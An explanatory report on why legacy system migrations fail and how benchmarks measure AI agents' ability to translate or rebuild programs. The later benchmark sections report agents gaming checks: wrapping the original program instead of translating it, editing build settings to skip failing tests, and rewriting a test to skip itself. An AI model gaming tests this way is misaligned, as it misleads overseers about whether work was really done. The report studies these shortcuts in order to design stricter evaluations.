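| Infrastructure | Partial | None reported | Major | Partial |
| Cutover decision | Major | Major | Major | Never launched |
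| Management and contracts | Major | Major | Major | Major |

Error-free code alone would probably not have prevented any of the four failures. Queensland's payroll system would still have lacked pay rules that nobody had given to IBM, and Phoenix would still have lacked the functions that its executives cut. TSB's data centres would still have been untested, and the FBI's requirements would still have kept changing. Better code would have made some of the failures less severe, especially in Queensland, where programming mistakes directly affected people's pay.

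If the owners could have ordered a perfect translation of the old system instead of the projects they chose, that might have prevented two of the four failures. Queensland is the stronger candidate, because it already wanted a like-for-like replacement and was in a hurry only because LATTICE was losing support. Even so, somebody would have had to add the new pay agreement, and the state would have needed access to the supplier's code. A translated Canadian payroll would have kept functions that Phoenix lacked, but the backlog at the pay centre was growing before Phoenix arrived.

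A perfect translation would have reproduced a system the FBI had already decided was inadequate. TSB's contract allowed it to take a copy of the Lloyds platform and have another company run it, which would have been even closer to the original than a translation. TSB would still have had to set up the copy, test it under load and move 5.2 million customers across.

These cases therefore give only limited support to the premise that large migrations fail because of hidden engineering difficulty. Queensland's missing pay rules and TSB's data centre errors were engineering problems that the teams did not fully foresee. But managers launched all three of the systems that went live even though they had been warned or had skipped tests that could have exposed serious problems.

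## Why is an old system's behaviour so hard to reproduce?

An old system's behaviour is hard to reproduce because no document describes all of it. Some of it exists only in the code, and some comes from the programming language, the stored data or the order in which jobs run. Other systems may rely on details that nobody planned. A large system has thousands of such behaviours, so even a careful migration will probably get a few wrong. Finding them takes up much of the project.

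### What practitioners report

For *Industrial Perception of Legacy Software Systems and Their Modernization* (2014), Batlajery, Khadka and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 22 Dutch organisations, who had worked in IT for an average of more than 19 years. They then checked their findings with an online survey of 198 people, 176 of whom had experience with legacy systems.

The survey asked respondents to rate how challenging various problems were in modernisation projects. The share choosing one of the top two ratings was 64% for time limits, 62% for funding, 61% for lack of knowledge, 60% for data migration, 56% for testing and 50% for extracting business rules from the old system. Technical and organisational problems ranked about equally, much as they did in the official inquiries. The researchers recruited respondents partly through online groups about legacy migration, and the answers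 are opinions rather than records of what delayed each project.

Later reviews disagree about how much the human side matters. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* cites a 2025 literature review by Assunção and others, which found that researchers most often named poor tools as the main challenge and said little about the people involved. A 2024 review by Hogan and others gave more weight to fitting the new system into an organisation's existing processes.

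The same paper measured how well people know their own legacy systems. Its researchers spent six months with 14 stakeholders at a European energy company, drawing up requirements for a new reporting system. They then asked whether each requirement was understandable, whether it met a need, and whether the current systems already covered it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the answers scored 0.94 on the first question and 0.90 on the second, but only 0.45 on the third. There was no requirement for which everyone agreed on what the current systems did. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the company used different applications in different countries.

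### Rules that exist only in the code

Suppose the payroll program has a rule that anyone in department 47 who works fewer than four hours is paid for four. It dates from a 1988 agreement that guaranteed maintenance staff four hours' pay whenever the employer called them out. The agreement is lost and the people who negotiated it have retired. A programmer who builds the Java version from the staff handbook will leave the rule out, and one who reads the COBOL may take it for a mistake.

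*AgentModernize* (2026) lists places where a system's rules are harder to spot than in explicit instructions, including default values, error handling and dependencies between modules. For example, if payroll uses a 5% pension contribution whenever the rate is blank, the only trace of that rule may be the starting value of a variable.

Duplication makes an old system's behaviour harder to identify. *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* describes an industrial system with more than 1,500 web pages, many of them similar in structure but different in detail. Someone has to work out which differences are deliberate, but fewer and fewer staff know the system well.

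Undocumented rules are a bigger problem for rewrites than for ports, because a port can carry a rule across without anyone understanding it. *CoSTAR* (2026) nevertheless calls direct translation a "seemingly attractive shortcut" and reports that earlier studies favour understanding the system first. Language models may also have been trained on little legacy code. In a count that *CoSTAR* cites, COBOL makes up 0.0186% of programming-language text, because companies keep much of their COBOL confidential.

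### Accidental behaviour and Hyrum's law

The pension fund's software reads the employer's payment file and treats the first line for each employee as base pay. Nobody ever agreed on this order, but the COBOL program happens to write base pay before bonuses. The Java replacement writes the same amounts but sometimes puts the bonus first, so the fund calculates contributions from the wrong figure.

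The Google engineer Hyrum Wright described this problem in general terms in what is known as Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its documentation specifies. Google's book on software engineering treats the law as a dominant factor in changing software over time.

*Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* gives an example from Google. The documentation for HashMap, a Java data structure, warns that its contents can come out in any order. In practice the order stayed the same for years, until a major new version of Java changed it. By then, programmers had written code and tests that worked only with the old order, and a large company could have thousands of such cases. JUnit, a popular testing tool, responded by making the old accidental order official. Google's engineers instead made the order random so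 that nobody could rely on it again. But code can depend on randomness too, and Google's book mentions code that used a random order as a crude random-number generator.

Hyrum's law comes from engineers whose software has a huge number of users. A payroll program that exchanges files with a dozen other systems will have fewer hidden dependants, and the employer can ask the owners of those systems what their systems need. But the owners may not know, and an agent that sees only the payroll code cannot find out.

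### Behaviour that comes from the language

The COBOL program calculates a daily rate by dividing an annual salary of $50,000 by 260 working days. The result is about $192.3077, but the field that stores it has two decimal places, so COBOL keeps $192.30. For 21 days' work the employee gets $4,038.30. A Java program that keeps all the digits until the end would pay $4,038.46.

The line of COBOL that does the division doesn't show this. *CoSTAR* points out that COBOL defines its data in one part of the program and puts the instructions in another, so a translator has to read both. Java can do exact decimal arithmetic too, but the programmer has to choose the precision and rounding at each step.

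Sort order can change as well. IBM mainframes traditionally use a character code called EBCDIC, which puts letters before digits, while ASCII, the code common elsewhere, puts digits first. The same sort instruction can therefore put employee A12 before employee 112 on a mainframe and after 112 on a machine that uses ASCII.

The old program may itself behave differently when it is run on another machine to provide the standard of comparison. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration at American Express in which the team ran the COBOL on an ordinary workstation with a free compiler. The paper warns that differences between this compiler and the mainframe's could go unnoticed. Java that matches the COBOL perfectly on the workstation might still differ from what the mainframe does.

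Newer languages have the same problem. At Bloomberg, Corchero and colleagues had to list the outside packages that each Python program needed, but the name a program uses for a package often differs from the package's official name. If the migration tool picked the wrong package, the program still built and passed the automatic checks, then failed when its owners ran it.

### Odd historical data

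For decades the employer's clerks typed 99/99/99 as the end date for permanent staff, because the form would not accept a blank. The COBOL program compares the six digits with today's date and pays the employee because 999999 is larger. Java's date type would reject the value. A conversion script might change it to the last day of 1999, and the new program would then treat the employee as having left long ago.

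The COBOL contains no trace of the clerks' habit, so the team can find it only by looking at the data. Ferenczi and colleagues had no data for their American Express tests, so they generated inputs from the program's record layouts. A layout shows that a field holds six digits, but not that thousands of people's records have nines in it. Real records may also contain errors, as the pay data copied to Canada's Phoenix system did.

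### Timing and batch order

Old business systems do much of their work in batches, in which a program processes a whole set of records at a scheduled time. Suppose the employer's mainframe loads new pay rates at 6 pm on the last day of the month and runs payroll at 8 pm. A raise that a manager enters at 7 pm takes effect the following month. The new system reads live pay rates at 8 pm, so it pays the raise a month early. Both programs calculate pay correctly, but the new one doesn't apply the 6 pm deadline because that deadline existed only in the mainframe's schedule.

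Order also matters within a program. A typical run in the American Express tests made 244 exchanges with databases, files and other programs, and the researchers checked that the Java version made them in the same order as the COBOL original. The tests supplied prepared answers in place of the real databases and programs, so they could not show what happens when a real database is slow or two jobs change the same record.

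Source code may not show which parts of a system are still in use. Corchero and colleagues used logs from running systems to find out which scripts people ran and which versions of other software those scripts relied on.

### Requirements that change during the project

While the team builds the Java program, tax rates change, the employer signs a new pay agreement and the bank introduces a new file format. For each change, the programmers have to update both the COBOL program, which still runs the payroll, and the Java program.

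The best-known research on how software changes began with Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, who analysed 21 releases of IBM's OS/360 operating system. They proposed three laws:

- Continuing change. A system in use keeps changing until its owners judge it cheaper to freeze and recreate it.
- Increasing entropy. Its structure becomes more disordered unless somebody works to prevent this.
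- Statistically smooth growth. Growth looks erratic from one release to the next but follows a regular long-term trend.

Lehman later expanded the list to eight. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) tested all eight on 705 releases of nine open-source programs, with a combined history of 108 years. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. The other six failed for some programs or depended on how the researchers measured them. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) found that growth in open-source projects was mostly not smooth. Continuing change, the "law" that matters most for migrations, has held up well.

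An old system can change a lot during a migration. Kemerer and Slaughter, cited by Neamtiu and colleagues, studied COBOL financial software that underwent more than 25,000 changes in just over twenty years, or roughly 1,200 a year. At that rate, a three-year migration would have had to include about 3,600 changes. The employer can postpone optional changes, but not those required by new tax laws.

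In the nine open-source programs, however, most changes fell in a small fraction of the code. If payroll follows the same pattern, the team could migrate the stable parts first and leave the tax rules until shortly before cutover. A shorter project would also have fewer changes to incorporate.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a system has 6,000 separate behaviours. This is not an extreme number, since the American Express program alone has 33,429 lines and 3,806 branches, meaning directions that the program can take at a decision. If the migration reproduces each behaviour correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all 6,000 are right is

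P(all correct) = p^6000

| Chance that each behaviour is right | Expected number wrong | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6 | 0.25% |
| 99.99% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.999% | 0.06 | 94% |

Even a team that averages one error per 1,000 behaviours has almost no chance of reproducing the whole system perfectly. To have a 50% chance, it must average no more than about one error per 8,700 behaviours.

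Real errors are correlated. If the team mistranslates payroll's only rounding routine, every calculation that uses it will be wrong. Suppose the 6,000 behaviours fall into 60 groups of 100, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If each group has a 99.9% chance of being right, the expected number of wrong behaviours is still six, but the chance of a perfect system rises from 0.25% to 94%. The other 6% of the time, at least a hundred behaviours fail together, which is worse for users but easier to notice.

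The calculation is therefore only a guide. It also treats every behaviour as equally important, though an employer can live with a misaligned payslip. And it describes the system before anyone has corrected it, though a team can fix any error it finds.

### Why a test suite cannot define the behaviour

Teams look for the remaining errors with tests, but a test suite covers only a sample of what a system does. If an employee's pay depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether they work nights or belong to the pension scheme, there are more than a million combinations. Two programs can give the same answers in every test and still differ in cases that weren't tested. If no test produces a fraction of a cent, for instance, a program that rounds and one that drops the extra digits will both pass. Belady and Lehman wrote in 1976 that tests can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none.

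In the American Express study, the Java program matched the COBOL in all 849 tests, but those tests covered only 78.1% of the program's branches. The first 50 tests alone covered 47.8%. The researchers stopped at 78.1% because they had reached their target for another measure of coverage, and they included only runs that ended successfully.

They then checked what the tests could detect by adding 450 defects to the Java code, one at a time. The tests caught 47.6% of them. The table gives results for five of the ten types of defect, counting only defects in code that at least one test ran.

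| Defect added to the Java | Caught |
|---|---|
| Deleted a write to a file | 43 of 43 |
| Reversed a condition | 39 of 42 |
| Changed a comparison | 22 of 43 |
| Swapped AND and OR | 13 of 45 |
| Altered precision or rounding | 0 of 35 |

The tests caught large errors well but often missed subtle ones. They ran the code with altered rounding, but never with numbers for which the rounding changed a result that the researchers compared. The researchers examined 32 of the defects that the tests had missed, and 26 would have shown up only with different inputs. The other six did not change the program's behaviour, so the overall figure slightly understates how good the tests were. Artificial defects may also differ from the mistakes an agent would make.

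### Why the last part takes so long

Suppose the payroll team has 1,000 tests and all of them fail at first. A faulty date routine causes 600 of the failures, a wrong tax table causes 250, and a misread overtime rule causes 100. The last 50 tests fail for 50 different reasons. After three repairs, 95% of the tests pass, but 50 of the 53 causes remain. If each repair takes a day, that is 94% of the work.

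Early progress is misleading because the errors that break the most tests are the easiest to notice, and fixing them brings the biggest gains. The remaining errors tend to involve rare combinations of circumstances, and to fix one the team may have to find out why the old program treats a handful of employees differently. A repair can also break something that worked before, so the agents at American Express had to rerun the tests after repairs. The team fixed 61 defects in the Java code during the project.

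Some of the remaining work does not show up in the test results because no test covers it. *VAPU* (2025) describes an earlier project involving COBOL and Java in which the testing phase caused a year's delay. Belady and Lehman argue that, even after testing, releasing a system inevitably exposes new faults, because people use it in ways its developers did not expect.

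## How large a program can AI agents translate or rebuild in tests?

AI agents can translate or rebuild some programs of 15,000 to 20,000 lines almost perfectly. In early 2026 they failed most of the tests on programs of 50,000 lines or more. But the agents usually stopped in well under an hour, so those results are weak evidence of what a newer model could do with more time.

### Translating a program the agent can read

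In February 2026, researchers at Modelcode AI released *RepoMod-Bench*, a benchmark of 21 open-source programs totaling 1.6 million lines of code (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The programs range from a 14-line web service to a 211,000-line calculator. The agent receives the complete source code and an empty folder, and has to produce the same program in another language, such as Rust instead of C++. It can choose the new program's structure, so it can either port the original or rewrite it.

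A program's existing tests often call its code directly, so they can't be used on a version in another language. Li and colleagues avoided this by choosing only programs that people use through typed commands or web requests, which let them run the same 11,616 tests on both the originals and the translations. The original programs passed all the tests, which the agents never saw.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with each model. Each agent had one attempt of up to four hours per program, with no human help. Claude Code passed 48.2% of tests on average, OpenCode 43.0% with GPT-5.2 and 42.0% with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex CLI 30.4%. Scores fell steeply as the programs got larger.

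| Lines in the original | Programs | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 6 | 66.9% |
| 50,000 and over | 12 | 15.3% |

(Li and colleagues describe Ledger, an accounting program of 50,000 lines, as medium-sized, but their averages count it as large.)

The American Express program from the previous section, with 33,429 lines, would fall in the middle group, where results were erratic. For one program in that group, a tool for managing code changes, the four scores ranged from 0.5% to 99.5%. In the largest group, no agent passed more than 51.5% of the tests for any program. The best of the four scores for each of those 12 programs averaged about 27%.

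An employer who wants to switch off the old payroll system cares more about whether a translation is completely right. Of the 84 attempts, 15 passed every test. The largest program among them was a query tool of 19,300 lines. Codex CLI produced five of the 15, more than any other agent, but had the lowest average score because it tended to either succeed completely or fail badly.

Both models date from late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, so the scores are best read as a record of how agents performed in early 2026.

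### Why the large translations failed

Many of the agents stopped early. They worked an average of 16 to 39 minutes, depending on the agent, out of the four hours allowed. Codex CLI wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a 122,000-line website generator, and then ended its session. For a task manager with more than 52 commands, agents typically implemented 10 to 12.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents cannot judge the size of a job before they start, and that they struggle to keep track of how thousands of files fit together. Both may be true. But when an agent stops after half an hour, we can't tell what it would do in four hours, and the study did not try sending agents back to finish. Some of the collapse may reflect how the developers set up their agents to decide when a job is done.

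Other failures each came from a single mistake. One agent's translation of a tool that counts lines of code miscounted by one and failed 96% of the tests. In another translation, a syntax error stopped the program from loading. A programmer might fix either mistake in minutes, so a translation can be nearly finished and still score very low.

The researchers also blame differences between languages. Gitleaks, which searches code for passwords and other secrets, relies on search patterns that Go and Rust interpret differently. Both agents using GPT-5.2 passed under 6% of its tests, but both using Claude Opus 4.5 passed more than 90%, so some agents of the time could overcome this difference.

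The agents found it harder to overcome a lack of specialist knowledge. The 211,000-line calculator can rearrange equations as well as evaluate them, but no agent's version did much more than basic arithmetic. Li and colleagues call such programs a hard ceiling for the agents they tested.

The final instructions forbade agents from running the original program behind a thin wrapper. In a pilot on ten programs without that rule, Codex CLI passed 99.5% of tests, but it wrapped the original program in five cases and relied on other people's code in two more.

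### Rebuilding a program the agent cannot read

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took away the source code altogether. It developed a benchmark called MirrorCode with METR, which also funded the work. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, compression tools, interpreters (programs that run code in some language) and software for biologists. An attempt goes as follows:

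1. The agent gets the original program, which it can run but not read, together with documentation and some of the tests. It has no internet access.
2. It runs the original with any inputs it likes and observes the outputs.
3. It designs a new program and writes it in a language that the researchers have chosen. Without the internet, it cannot download other people's code to help.
4. It can check its work against the visible tests at any point and fix what fails. When the record of its work becomes too long for the model to handle, software condenses it so that the agent can continue.
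5. The agent submits its code. The grading system copies the code to a separate environment, where the original program is absent, and runs all the tests. On average, 34% of them are hidden from the agent until then.

The new program must match the original's output exactly, including its error messages. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

If the payroll program were in MirrorCode, the agent could run it but not read its COBOL code. It could enter 37.5 hours at $21.37 and see that the program calculates pay of $801.37. It would then have to work out that the program drops the third decimal place instead of rounding, try other amounts to confirm this, and reproduce the behaviour everywhere it applies.

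### The results from June 2026

In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported preliminary results and claimed in its title that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. At that point, Claude Opus 4.6 could rebuild almost every program in the benchmark of up to about 16,000 lines. The full benchmark has since launched, according to the 26 June issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026).

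The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led the June results with 56%, though every model failed the most complex tasks. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists three models and describes the figure as an average rate of perfect solutions. An agent that solves one program in all three attempts and a second in only one of three would score 67%, the average of 100% and 33%. A program that passes most but not all of its tests earns no credit.

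The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer working without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests; the one they failed covered a little-used command for handling dates. Under MirrorCode's rule, that counts as unsolved, though Epoch AI reasonably calls it near-perfect.

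If an engineer works 40 hours a week, the estimate comes to between 80 and 680 hours, which would make the agent between 6 and 49 times faster. To match the agent's cost, the engineer would have to work for between 37 cents and $3.14 an hour. Even the low estimate implies a big saving. But the estimate assumes that the engineer, like the agent, lacks the source code. A programmer who could read the Go code might finish much sooner, so an employer can't use the comparison to estimate how much an agent would save on an ordinary port. The wide range also makes it hard to convert the result into a time horizon.

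One failure in 2,001 tests is a very good result for most purposes. At the same rate, a system with 6,000 separate behaviours would have about three wrong. An error in a date command may inconvenience a few biologists, but a similar error in a payroll system could do more harm because payroll dates determine who is still treated as an employee.

### How much the budget matters

Epoch AI notes that many coding benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 of computing per task, even when the task would take a person weeks. A model may then fail because it used up its budget. MirrorCode allows far more. One attempt at one of its largest tasks ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Epoch AI cites this attempt to illustrate the budget, and its length does not show that the agent completed the task.

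Epoch AI also keeps a leaderboard that it updates as new models appear, but with different settings from those in the MirrorCode paper.

| | Leaderboard | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 15 medium and large ones | All 25 |
| Languages for the new version | Two, usually Go and Ada | Six for small and medium programs |
| Text the model may process per attempt | 10 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens, except for large programs |
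| Time limit | 7 days | None |

Epoch AI warns that scores from the two settings are not directly comparable. Leaving out the small programs should lower a model's score, and allowing more tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) should raise it. The one-week time limit could also matter, since it would have cut off the 19-day attempt. A newer model that beats 56% on the leaderboard may therefore have improved by more or less than the difference in scores suggests.

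Results were very different on ProgramBench, a similar benchmark that Meta released in May 2026. It contains 200 programs that the agent can run but not read. None of the nine models in Meta's original tests fully reproduced any of them. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised version of the benchmark, gives the limits as 1,000 steps and six hours. The gotree attempt took 14 hours, so it would have run out of time.

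The programs may also explain part of the gap. ProgramBench includes some huge ones, such as the video converter FFmpeg, whose user documentation covers only a tiny part of what a programmer would need to know to rebuild it. But the agents did not fully solve the benchmark's small utilities either. An AI agent wrote ProgramBench's tests after examining each original program. Vetto, a vendor promoting its own 50-task version, says that version adds controls for duplicated tests, faulty environments and unfairness. The benchmarks differ in so many ways that it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the budget.

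### COBOL, Fortran and other less common languages

MirrorCode tests Ada partly because models have been trained on relatively little of it. The same is true of many languages in legacy systems. Developers and business customers told OpenAI that coding models often struggled with such languages, and in October 2026 its *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced two tests aimed at this problem.

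According to OpenAI, in the first test, MultiLangBench, a model must build a database engine compatible with SQLite from scratch in each of 20 languages. SQLite is a widely used program for storing and searching data, and one of the larger programs in ProgramBench. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*).

This is strong evidence that the model can write a substantial program in languages with little training data. But the average score of 87.4% means about one test in eight failed, and an employer could not replace a working database with one that had so many errors. The average also comes from building the same program, a database, in 20 languages. A model that happens to be good at databases would do well in all 20, but might do worse on payroll software.

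MultiLangBench tests whether a model can write new software, so it involves no legacy program to migrate. OpenAI's second test gives a model an existing COBOL program and checks whether the model can translate it into another language without changing its behaviour.

Scores on an earlier benchmark were much lower. Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026) contains hundreds of tasks in COBOL, Fortran, BASIC, assembly language and old versions of C and Java. In April 2026 the best result was 42.5%, from Factory's agent using GPT-5.3 Codex. The same model scored 39.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Factory sells the top-scoring agent, but its lead over Codex CLI is small. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the difference between 42.5% and 87.4% does not measure how much models improved from April to October.

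### Has the model seen the program before?

Most of these tests use open-source programs. A model may have read their code during training, so it could partly remember the answer instead of working it out. This problem has already damaged one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI abandoned it, the company gave evidence of leaked answers that covered GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the two models tested in RepoMod-Bench.

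MirrorCode screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but it cannot rule out that memorisation helped.

The pattern is reassuring but could be misleading, because famous programs appear more often in training data and many of them are also large. Models might fail on memorised programs because of their size, even if memorisation helped somewhat. A fairer test would compare memorised and unfamiliar programs of similar difficulty.

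A screen can also miss some kinds of memory. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) points out that two pieces of code can do the same thing while looking quite different. The paper examines whether Olmo-3-32B, an open model, had retained the logic of code in its training data beyond what a search for copied text would find. If models can retain logic in this way, changing the language offers limited protection, because a model asked to rebuild a Go program in Ada could translate it from memory.

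Vetto argues that having read a program's code helps a model less than it might seem. A model trained on the statement "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B, a failure called the reversal curse. Similarly, a model that has read a program's code may be unable to recall that code from the program's behaviour. However, the documentation probably names the program, so the agent does not have to start from behaviour alone.

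One task in RepoMod-Bench somewhat supports Vetto's view. The agents had to translate the data-processing tool jq into Go, and a Go version called gojq already existed. The best agent passed only 50.9% of the tests. If gojq was in the model's training data, the agent evidently could not reproduce it.

An employer's private payroll program is unlikely to have appeared in any training data, but Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to unfamiliar code. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs out of its public release, which should keep their tests out of future training data. This doesn't prevent models from being trained on source code that is already public.

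### Is it easier to translate or to rebuild?

Reading the source helps most with rare cases. The rule that gives department 47 at least four hours' pay takes up a line or two of COBOL, and an agent that reads the whole program will come across it. An agent that can only run the program has to happen to try department 47 with a shift under four hours. If there are 100 departments and one shift in ten is that short, a random trial has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering the rule, and the agent still has to notice that the pay is odd.

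Running the original program helps reveal behaviour that the source does not make obvious, such as rounding and sort order. It also resolves disagreements about what confusing code does. According to Vetto, four leading agents on ProgramBench spent 23% to 34% of their actions probing the original program.

An agent without the source code also has to design a structure for the whole program, while an agent with the source can copy the old structure piece by piece. However, the agent without the source can't get stuck trying to understand 200,000 lines of someone else's code.

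We would expect an agent to do best when it can both read the source and run the original program. The agents in RepoMod-Bench had the source and the tools to build and run the original, yet Opus 4.5 did badly on large programs there, while Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly without seeing its source. These results don't show that hiding the source helps, because the gotree attempt also used a newer model, lasted much longer, involved a smaller program and gave the agent tests to check its work against. To measure how much the source helps, researchers would have to give one model the same programs and budget with and without it.

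A payroll migration would be easier than MirrorCode in one important way, because the agents would normally have the source code. But they may not have the good documentation and ready-made tests that MirrorCode provides.

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a much broader conclusion from MirrorCode in *Import AI 466*. He thinks the most important point is that an agent can find its way around an unfamiliar system using only inputs and outputs. He suggests that very capable agents might copy whatever they interact with and so "bootstrap their own form of industrial civilization".

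That is very different from rebuilding gotree. A command-line program responds immediately, gives the same output for the same input, and can be run a million times. Few things outside software are this easy to study, and even some software, such as a live payroll system, is not. An agent cannot create fake employees and pay them to test the system unless someone first builds a safe copy.

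## How can a test tell whether a migration really happened?

Tests that only check for unchanged behaviour cannot show that a migration happened, because the original system passes all of them. A benchmark also has to check that the new technology has replaced the old. SWE Refactor Bench checks both. In results reported in August 2026, agents fully succeeded in 28 of 520 attempts. The benchmark's standard is stricter than some owners of legacy systems need.

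### Why the original program gets full marks

Suppose an agent has to move the payroll program from COBOL to Java, and it hands back a ten-line Java program that runs the old COBOL program and passes on its output. A differential test takes its expected answers from the COBOL program, so it would compare that program with itself, and the agent would pass no matter how many tests there were.

A migration starts from a program that already works, so tests can pass even if the agent changes nothing. Hong and colleagues, who developed SWE Refactor Bench, call a benchmark's inability to distinguish a finished migration from an untouched copy "blindness". Benchmarks made of bug fixes don't have this problem, because at least one test fails before the repair and passes afterwards, which shows that the agent did something.

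Agents do take this shortcut, as Codex CLI did in the pilot of RepoMod-Bench.

### Early safeguards for Java upgrades

One solution is to pick programs that stop working when the technology around them changes. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) did this for upgrades from Java 8 to Java 17. The researchers found 6,554 open-source projects that built and passed their tests on Java 8. Almost three-quarters of these also built on Java 17, so an agent could have "upgraded" them by doing very little. The researchers excluded those projects and required the rest to have a permissive licence and tests that ran at least half of the code, which left 228 projects.

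Agents could still get rid of whatever failed. On one project, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the build settings to skip the two tests that no longer worked. On another, GPT-4.1 rewrote a test so that it silently skipped itself on newer versions of Java. FreshBrew therefore requires the project to compile, pass its original tests, and keep its test coverage (the share of lines the tests run) within five percentage points of the original. Coverage usually falls if an agent disables tests or deletes the code they run.

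Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result. Its upgrades compiled for 79.8% of the projects, passed the tests for 63.2%, and met all three requirements for 52.3%. The coverage rule rejected about one in six upgrades that passed their tests. Each model had one attempt per project, and much stronger models have appeared since.

The rule catches only large deletions. If a program has 10,000 lines and its tests run 8,000 of them, an agent can disable tests that cover 500 lines and stay within the limit. May and colleagues acknowledge that many cases of cheating fell below their threshold, and that coverage alone could not distinguish these cases from honest changes.

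*MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a more direct check a few months earlier. It checked that the compiled code's version number matched Java 17 and that the agent had kept the test methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met these basic requirements on 71.67% of 300 projects, but on only 53.33% when it also had to update outside packages to their latest major versions.

MigrationBench checks the version number as well as behaviour, so Hong and colleagues seem too harsh in listing it as having no check beyond behaviour. But the version check works only for upgrades within a language. It cannot show that Rust code has replaced C code, or that an old web framework is gone.

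### How SWE Refactor Bench works

SWE Refactor Bench contains 20 migrations of real open-source projects, from an 803-line upload server to the 358,006-line database SQLite. Seven change the language, seven the framework, three the platform and three the build toolchain. The agent gets the original program, the tools for the old and new technologies, and instructions. It has 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task, to work without internet access or human help.

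A migration must meet two conditions:

1. The new technology builds the program, and the old technology is absent from both the code and the build process.
2. Everything that an outsider can observe stays the same, including outputs, error codes, web responses and installed files.

The benchmark tests these conditions in three stages.

- **Audit.** A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers between five and ten questions written for that project. For a migration from C to Rust, the questions include whether the build still compiles any C and whether the new program contains a ready-made copy of the old one. The model judges each question three times and the majority counts. Failing any question fails the audit.
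- **Fixed checks.** The researchers ran the original programs and recorded what they did, which gave them 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks. The agent never sees the checks, and its program has to pass every one for its task.
- **Opposing agents.** Six other agents get both versions of the code and an hour each to find a difference that the fixed checks missed. Five search assigned areas and the sixth can look anywhere. To refute a migration, an agent must write a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the result must hold up three times. A written opinion that something looks wrong doesn't count.

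The score for one attempt is

S = A × B × (0.4 + 0.6 × s / 6)

where A is 1 if the program passes the audit and 0 if it does not, B is 1 if it passes every fixed check and 0 otherwise, and s is the number of opposing agents that find no difference.

If a program passes the audit and all the fixed checks, and four of the six opposing agents find nothing, its score is 1 × 1 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6) = 0.8. If it had failed a single fixed check, both B and the score would be 0.

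This scoring treats similar bugs very differently. A program scores zero if a fixed check finds a bug, but loses only 0.1 points for each opposing agent that finds one, so a program that all six agents refute still scores 0.4. Hong and colleagues defend the sliding scale by arguing that six failed searches are stronger evidence than one. That is a good reason to reward failed searches, but a single successful search already proves that the two programs differ. The number of accepted migrations is easier to interpret, because a program is accepted only if it passes the first two stages and all six agents find nothing.

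### What happened in the 520 attempts

Hong and colleagues tested eight models at various levels of reasoning effort, which made 26 configurations. Each had one attempt at each task.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Failed both the audit and the fixed checks | 150 |
| Passed every fixed check but failed the audit | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one fixed check | 252 |
| Passed both, but an opposing agent found a difference | 60 |
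| Accepted | 28 |

In total, 118 attempts passed every fixed check. A benchmark with only those checks would have counted all 118 as successes, more than four times the number that passed all three stages.

By far the most common outcome was a migration that changed the program's behaviour. Of the 340 attempts that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks but only 26% passed them all, as we would expect when each of thousands of behaviours has a small chance of being wrong.

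In one task, agents had to move a website called Conduit from the Vue framework to React. When someone opens the original site's home page, the address changes from "/" to "/#/". It stayed at "/" in the React versions by four models. Each of these versions passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks but scored zero. Hong and colleagues say the change would break every bookmark and shared link to the site.

The opposing agents found stranger differences. In one task, agents had to move go-yaml, a library that reads the settings-file format YAML, from the language Go to Zig. The original accepts a comma in place of a decimal point in the seconds of a timestamp, because Go's own date routine does. It reads "2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z" as a date, while one Zig version read it as ordinary text. None of the task's 10,271 fixed checks covered this case. A payroll migration could easily lose inherited behaviour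 like this.

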